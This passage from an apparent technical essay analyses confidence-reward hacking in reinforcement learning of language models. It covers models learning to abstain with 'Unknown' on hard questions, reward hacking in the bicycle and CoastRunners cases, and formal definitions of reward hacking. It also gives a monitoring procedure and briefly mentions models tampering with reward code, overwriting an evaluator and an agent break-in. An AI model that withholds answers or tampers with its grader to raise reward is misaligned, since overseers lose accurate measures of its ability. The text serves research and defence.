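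Even a non-hackable reward can favour giving up for a while. The guarantee covers only honest confidence reports, and a badly overconfident model earns less from its attempts than from writing "Unknown" at confidence 0. It can avoid this loss by lowering its confidence or by giving up, and early training may reinforce both. Under the hybrid, honest attempts earn more than giving up once the model's confidence has come down, so it can recover if it still makes some attempts. With k = 2, honest attempts don't earn more than giving up on most DeepMath questions, even after the confidence has come down.

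The initial loss was almost as large on BigMath, at about −1.1 with k = 2, so the two datasets must differ in some other way, possibly in how quickly the attempts improved. Before any further training, the original Qwen 2.5 solved 56 per cent of BigMath and 32 per cent of DeepMath when asked for its answer in the format used for reinforcement learning. Preparatory fine-tuning then lowered these figures to 25 and 16 per cent. The model therefore already had the skill needed to pass the break-even point on BigMath, and a few updates may have been enough to recover it. On DeepMath, the same recovery would still have left attempts below the break-even point on average.

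The formatting rewards could also have encouraged the model to answer with a short "Unknown". Tan and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 up to 2.8 points per response for following the required format, including 1 point for a valid confidence. An attempt that reached the 2,048-token limit mid-reasoning lost more than 2 of these points, and the grader then scored it as a wrong answer at full confidence. A short "Unknown" avoided this risk. The researchers report few formatting failures in most of these runs, which counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude a short burst of early failures.

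A designer could test the overconfidence explanation by teaching the model to lower its stated confidence on a fixed set of its own answers before starting reinforcement learning. If the explanation is right, collapses should become rarer. Starting with a small weight on the confidence term and raising it gradually would test the same idea.

### A larger model that did not give up

Damani and colleagues report more reassuring results. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with k = 1, answered 62.1 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0 per cent for the 1-or-0 reward, while calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six question sets it wasn't trained on, its accuracy was 56.2 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for the 1-or-0 reward, and its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. On maths problems, the k = 1 reward reduced calibration error from 0.26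 to 0.10.

In their comparison, mentioned earlier, the logarithmic reward led the model to fail deliberately in a toy task but caused no collapse on HotpotQA. Their HotpotQA training questions often lacked relevant paragraphs, much like the modified set on which the same formula reduced Tan and colleagues' smaller model to 9.5 per cent. However, the two studies used different models, starting points and graders. A clean run with one model is therefore poor evidence that a hackable reward will be safe with another.

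### Losses that look like the exploit

**A non-hackable reward can lower accuracy.** The Brier-log hybrid reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy on DeepMath from 42.4 to 26.4 per cent. Relative to the 1-or-0 reward, accuracy was 38 per cent lower on easy questions, 43 per cent lower on medium and 30 per cent lower on hard, whereas on the modified HotpotQA the loss was concentrated on hard questions. But the DeepMath labels are a poor measure of difficulty for this model, since it did better on "hard" questions than on "medium" ones even before training.

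Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also found lower accuracy on maths problems with the k = 1 reward than with the 1-or-0 reward. The difference was 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

Under their own reward, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is correct, the reward penalises any gap between this and the model's confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning. The losses for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama shrank to 0.3 and 2.8 points, and calibration improved. This reward gives no incentive to fail, because a wrong answer earns at most 0 and a correct answer with both confidences at 0 also earns 0. But it encourages the model to understate its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer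 has a 0.5 probability of being correct, the best stated confidence in the answer is 0.4. This may help with overconfident models, but it does not train them to report their confidence honestly.

**Formatting failures can look like lost ability.** The untrained Qwen 2.5 scored 44.0 per cent on HotpotQA when asked for its answer in one format and 4.8 per cent in another. On DeepMath, Qwen 3 scored 45.3 per cent after training with the 1-or-0 reward and 78.7 per cent after training with the hackable logarithmic reward. Tan and colleagues attribute Qwen 3's irregular results on DeepMath to badly formatted answers. Both judges counted fewer than 2 per cent of the 1-or-0 model's answers as abstentions, so abstaining does not explain its low score. Because the control run was faulty, comparing against it would have made an exploitable reward look like a large improvement.

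**Some abstention is left over from before training.** On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 3 abstained in 13.3 per cent of its answers before training, 12.5 per cent after training with k = 1, and 2.8 per cent after training with the 1-or-0 reward. The k = 1 reward therefore left the abstention rate almost unchanged, though the result could look like mild hacking if compared only with the 1-or-0 run. The user may still lose something because, by the same estimate as before, the abstentions on medium questions replaced attempts with about a 38 per cent chance of success. A non-hackable reward favours those attempts, but only weakly, since p² is 0.14 at p = 0.38.

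### How dividing by the spread distorts confidence

Bereket and Leskovec traced one form of overconfidence to the step that divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose p = 0.8, the reward is the squared error with k = 1, and half the responses in each group of eight state a confidence of 0.8 while the others state 0.9. The average reward is higher for 0.8. But in 17 per cent of groups all eight answers are correct, and then 0.9 earns 0.99 and 0.8 earns 0.96. Dividing by the spread magnifies this difference of 0.03 to 2. In a group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, the rewards vary much more, so the same difference between two correct answers becomes only about 0.04. The groups with all correct answers therefore outweigh the others, and training pushes the confidence up to 0.9 and beyond.

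For hard questions the division has the opposite effect and can imitate the exploit. Take p = 0.2 and the same reward, with seven honest attempts at confidence 0.2 and one "Unknown" at 0. Without the division, the "Unknown" scores on average 0.035 below the group mean, so training makes it rarer. With the division, it scores on average 0.31 above, because all seven attempts fail in a fifth of groups, and there the division inflates the "Unknown"'s tiny lead to 2.6. Real attempts would vary more in their confidence, which weakens the effect. A designer who sees abstention rise under a non-hackable reward should check whether the training uses this division before doubting the reward formula.

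### A monitoring procedure

The first step is to train a control run that uses the 1-or-0 reward and is otherwise identical, with the same prompt, formatting reward, length limit and number of updates. The next is to check the control's rate of unreadable answers before comparing anything with it. If a full control run would take too much compute, a shorter one on a sample of the training questions is better than using the model's accuracy from before training as the baseline.

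The next step is to compare accuracy by difficulty. Questions should be grouped by how often the starting model solves them over several responses, so that the groups reflect difficulty for this model, and the groups should stay fixed. The warning sign is accuracy that falls further below the control's as the questions get harder. With one response to each of 1,000 questions and accuracy near 40 per cent, sampling alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points between two runs, so small differences mean little.

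The exploit is easier to recognise if the full distribution of stated confidence is recorded at each checkpoint. An alarm set at exactly 0 would have missed Gemma's collapse, so it is better to track the share of answers below 10 per cent and look for many answers at a single low value. Honest models also report low confidence on hard questions, so it helps to read a sample of the low-confidence answers to see whether they are real attempts. An abstention judge can overlook a meaningless or deliberately wrong answer.

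Abstention should be measured separately, against both the control and the starting model. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, two judges put Qwen 3's abstention rate on hard questions at 53 and 56 per cent after training with k = 2. They agreed on the pattern but not the exact rate, so the same judge should be used throughout. It also helps to track the share of groups in which the model abstains in all eight responses, since it no longer learns anything from those questions.

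The most direct test is to ask the abandoned questions again with a plain prompt that requests only the best answer and doesn't mention confidence or scoring. The evaluator should sample several responses to each question. If the model still writes "Unknown", the evaluator can begin the response with "Final Answer:", as Tan and colleagues did to recover missing answers. The control model should answer the same questions under the same prompt.

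Suppose the model gives up on 300 of 1,000 questions. If it gets 25 per cent of them right under the new prompt and the control gets 27 per cent, it was withholding about 75 correct answers, or 7.5 percentage points of accuracy. If both get 2 per cent, giving up lost the user very few correct answers. If the model gets 5 per cent and the control 27 per cent, the run has probably kept the model from learning to solve these questions. The model may also still be giving up under the new prompt, so someone should read the responses.

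If the test confirms the exploit, fixing the reward formula and continuing from the latest checkpoint may not be enough. Eight identical abstentions earn the same reward under any formula, so the designer should return to a checkpoint saved before attempts became rare.

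## How this compares with other reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Researchers had seen rewards encourage the wrong behaviour long before they asked language models to state their confidence. In the best-known cases, as with giving up, the learning algorithm worked, and the agent scored highly on the reward its designers had written. The cases differ in what was wrong with the reward, and therefore in whether a designer could have found the fault before training.

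### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

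A model that writes "Unknown" with zero confidence has likewise learned a policy that gets more reward than the one its designer intended. But the bicycle agent got more reward with every lap, while the model gets one reward per answer. Under the squared-error rewards, its nonsense answer gets a reward of 0, so the model gains only by avoiding an expected loss. Padding under a length reward is closer to the bicycle case, because the model gets more reward by continuing to write without getting any closer to an answer.

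OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

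The confidence reward most like the boat game's is squared error alone. It has no term for a correct answer, just as the game's reward had none for progress, so an agent can get an excellent score without doing the task. A reward that includes correctness but gives it too little weight is less similar. The boat's problem was also obvious within a minute of watching, whereas a model that gives up only on hard questions can be mistaken for a cautious one.

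### Extra rewards that cancel around a loop

The progress reward for the bicycle is an example of shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Klassen illustrates the danger with a short path to a goal worth 100 points, where the agent loses 1 point for every step. If the designer adds 3 points for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent can then gain points forever by going back and forth.

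Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. With no discounting, γ = 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. In Klassen's example, the potentials along the path are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3. These cancel, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

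The same cancellation happens around any loop. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

The potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, the extra rewards over n steps add up to γⁿ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(first state) whatever the agent did in between. This shaping therefore changes the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the policies stay in the same order.

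DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. To make this reward potential-based, the designer would have had to subtract a target's points when the target reappeared, so that circling gained nothing. To make the boat race, the designer would also have had to reward finishing, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the underlying reward, and in OpenAI's account the game's score was the whole reward.

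Rewarding a language model for each reasoning step that makes progress could cause the same problem as in the bicycle example, because the model could make a wrong step and then earn reward for correcting it. Basing the reward on the change in a potential Φ prevents this. If Φ is the estimated chance of success, a wrong step that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 loses 0.2 points, and the correction only earns them back.

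### Why confidence rewards need a different guarantee

The confidence term in a correctness-dependent reward is not potential-based shaping. Suppose a model can choose between two answers to a question, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Under the 1-or-0 reward, the answers earn 0.30 and 0.60 on average. If the model reports these probabilities as its confidence, subtracting the squared error lowers the averages to 0.09 and 0.36, so the better answer still earns more. But the first average falls by 0.21 and the second by 0.24, whereas potential-based shaping would have changed both by the same amount.

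Ng and colleagues also proved that potentials are the only added rewards that preserve the best policy in every environment. Any other added reward can change the best policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. With confidence rewards, the designer can assume that each response gets a single mark and that a confidence stated after the answer does not change the chance that the answer is correct. Under these assumptions, Tan and colleagues proved that a proper reward never favours a worse answer as long as f is at least as large as g at zero confidence.

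The guarantee for potentials covers every policy, including poor ones, while the guarantee for confidence rewards covers only the best payoff at each success probability. A badly overconfident model, such as Qwen 2.5 at the start of its DeepMath training, can therefore gain by giving up even under a non-hackable reward.

Potential-based shaping cannot teach calibration because it leaves the order of policies unchanged. Under the 1-or-0 reward, an answer gets the same reward whether the model reports its confidence honestly or claims certainty, and shaping preserves that tie. A confidence reward therefore has to change the order of policies. The designer only needs the highest-ranked policy to give its best answer.

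### Policies that accuracy and reward rank in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two rewards, usually the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy, which the designer uses in training. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

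J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. A tie under either reward does not count.

The table applies this to a question where the model's best answer has p = 0.3. The last two columns give the average reward when a correct answer earns 1 point and the squared error has weight k. Tan and colleagues call these rewards Brier-1 and Brier-2.

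| Policy | Accuracy | Brier-1 (k = 1) | Brier-2 (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer, confidence 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 | −0.12 |
| Best answer, confidence 1 | 0.30 | −0.400 | −1.10 |
| Nonsense, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half honest attempts, half nonsense | 0.15 | 0.045 | −0.06 |

The honest attempt is 30 points more accurate than nonsense but gets 0.12 less reward under Brier-2. Accuracy and Brier-2 are therefore a hackable pair, and a model can exploit this by answering with nonsense.

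Brier-1 also forms a hackable pair with accuracy, although it is non-hackable in Tan and colleagues' sense. The half-and-half policy earns more under Brier-1 than the best answer stated with certainty, but it is half as accurate. "Non-hackable" therefore has two meanings in this literature, and a designer who reads that a reward is non-hackable should check which one the author means.

### How both results can be true

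The reversal under Brier-1 is an instance of the main result of Skalse and colleagues. Their result covers the set of all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over that set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return.

This is because a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion. The policies in the first two rows of the table have equal accuracy but differ by 0.49 under Brier-1. Mixing a little nonsense into the honest attempts makes that policy slightly less accurate than the other, but it still scores higher under Brier-1, so the two rewards rank the policies differently. The same can happen whenever one reward distinguishes between policies that the other scores equally. A reward that makes honest confidence worthwhile must distinguish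 between equally accurate policies, so every such reward is hackable with respect to accuracy under this definition.

The theorem about confidence rewards does not conflict with this, because it concerns the highest reward available on each question, not the order of most pairs of policies. The honest attempt has the highest entry in the Brier-1 column, even though some of the lower entries are not in order of accuracy. In the Brier-2 column, the highest entry is for nonsense.

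Considering only policies close to the best does not rule out the reversals, because Skalse and colleagues prove that their result still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the maximum reward. But such a reversal may still do little damage. Under Brier-1, a response with success probability p earns at most p². If the model's best answer to a question has success probability p*, then p² is at most p* · p, so a policy with an average accuracy of a on that question earns at most p* · a. With p* = 0.6, the maximum reward is 0.36, and a policy within 0.01 of it must have an accuracy of at least 58.3 per cent.

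On a hard question with p* = 0.1, the maximum reward is only 0.01, so a model that gives up every time is within 0.01 of it. The guarantee still holds, but only by a small margin. If training gets close to the maximum reward without reaching it, the model could lose most of its accuracy on such questions.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. Brier-2 had similarly mixed results, lowering accuracy in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset that Tan and colleagues tried.

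How strict the result is also depends on whether policies can be mixed freely. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every reward can form an unhackable pair with another reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. This helps little with language models, because they choose their words partly at random and their probabilities shift gradually in training.

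### A definition that starts from the untrained model

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its method avoids hacking.

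For confidence rewards, whether a run counts as reward hacking can depend on the baseline. On the modified HotpotQA, training with Brier-2 left Qwen 2.5 slightly more accurate than it was at the start, but far less accurate than the 1-or-0 run did. If accuracy is the true reward and the starting model is the base policy, the Brier-2 run does not meet the definition of reward hacking, but the total collapse on DeepMath does. The definition is therefore suited to finding training that makes a model worse, but it can miss selective hacking, in which the model improves less than it should have.

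### A missing term or a wrong exchange rate

The bicycle's reward had no penalty for riding away, and the boat's had no term for progress. In many documented cases, as in these two, the reward leaves out something the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but gets a reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Raising the reward for the attic would not help, because the robot would still get nothing for the other rooms.

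Brier-2 leaves out neither of the quantities the designer asked for. It measures correctness and it measures the squared error of the confidence, but it puts the wrong exchange rate between them. By giving up on a question, a model loses p correct answers on average and removes p(1 − p) of expected squared error. The trade raises its reward if

k · p(1 − p) > p, or k > 1/(1 − p).

This is the earlier break-even point, solved for k. At p = 0.3, giving up pays once k exceeds about 1.43.

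Wrong exchange rates also occur elsewhere. In another version of the cleaning example, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot gets 1 point for each. The robot earns 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 point for cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner values the clean kitchen more (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, equal points would be harmless. The reward includes every room, so whether it works depends entirely on how the points compare with the rooms' values to the owner.

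The confidence case is unusual because a designer needs to know so little to check those numbers. The formulas are given, and the only unknown is p, which lies between 0 and 1, so the designer can test every possible value before training. To predict the boat's behaviour, OpenAI would have had to notice that three targets stood close together in a lagoon and reappeared in time for a circling boat to hit them again. The bicycle case falls in between, because a designer who thought to check a loop could have found the fault with simple addition.

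The distinction is not exact, because some confidence rewards also leave something out. Squared error alone has no term for correctness. Any reward that relies on a grader measures whether the grader accepts the answer, which may differ from what the designer wanted, as when a program passes the tests without solving the task. A designer cannot find that fault by examining f and g.

### Whether "hacking" is the right word

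An influential 2016 definition of "reward hacking" covered two kinds of behaviour. An agent might tamper with the reward signal, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it, or it might find an unintended way to score well without tampering with it. Recent critics want to separate the two and call the second "specification gaming". They point out that language models often find unintended solutions but have rarely been seen to pursue the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to nudge a Claude model in stages towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Using one name for both behaviours may lead readers to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

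Another objection is that the word "hacking" blames the model for the designer's mistake. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has made this objection more pressing. On this view, the model has done what training is for by finding behavior that earns a high reward, and the designer dislikes that behavior, so "misspecified objective" is the accurate name. OpenAI used similar language in 2016, when it presented the boat as a case of misspecifying the reward function.

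Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" broadly and treat tampering with the reward signal as a special case of it. They mention an earlier proposal to distinguish tampering from gaming but find the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its record of the agent's situation includes the effects of the tampering. The 2025 paper on repairing reward functions classifies cases only by how much true reward the policy earns, so the agent's method doesn't affect the classification. Tan and colleagues also used the term broadly in 2026 when they named "confidence reward hacking".

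"Misspecified objective" describes that exploit better than "hacking" does, because the model leaves the grader and the reward code alone, and the code computes every term correctly. Calling it "hacking" may lead a designer to look for a security hole when the fix is to change a coefficient. People who call it misspecification often also make a more pessimistic claim, that almost no reward for a complex task can be fully right and that stronger models will eventually find whatever gap remains. This claim is too strong for the confidence formula, because a designer can prove that deliberate failure does not increase the expected reward at any value of p. It is more persuasive about the grader. The small model that learned to overwrite its evaluator was tampering with its reward in the narrowest sense, and no choice of f and g would have prevented that.
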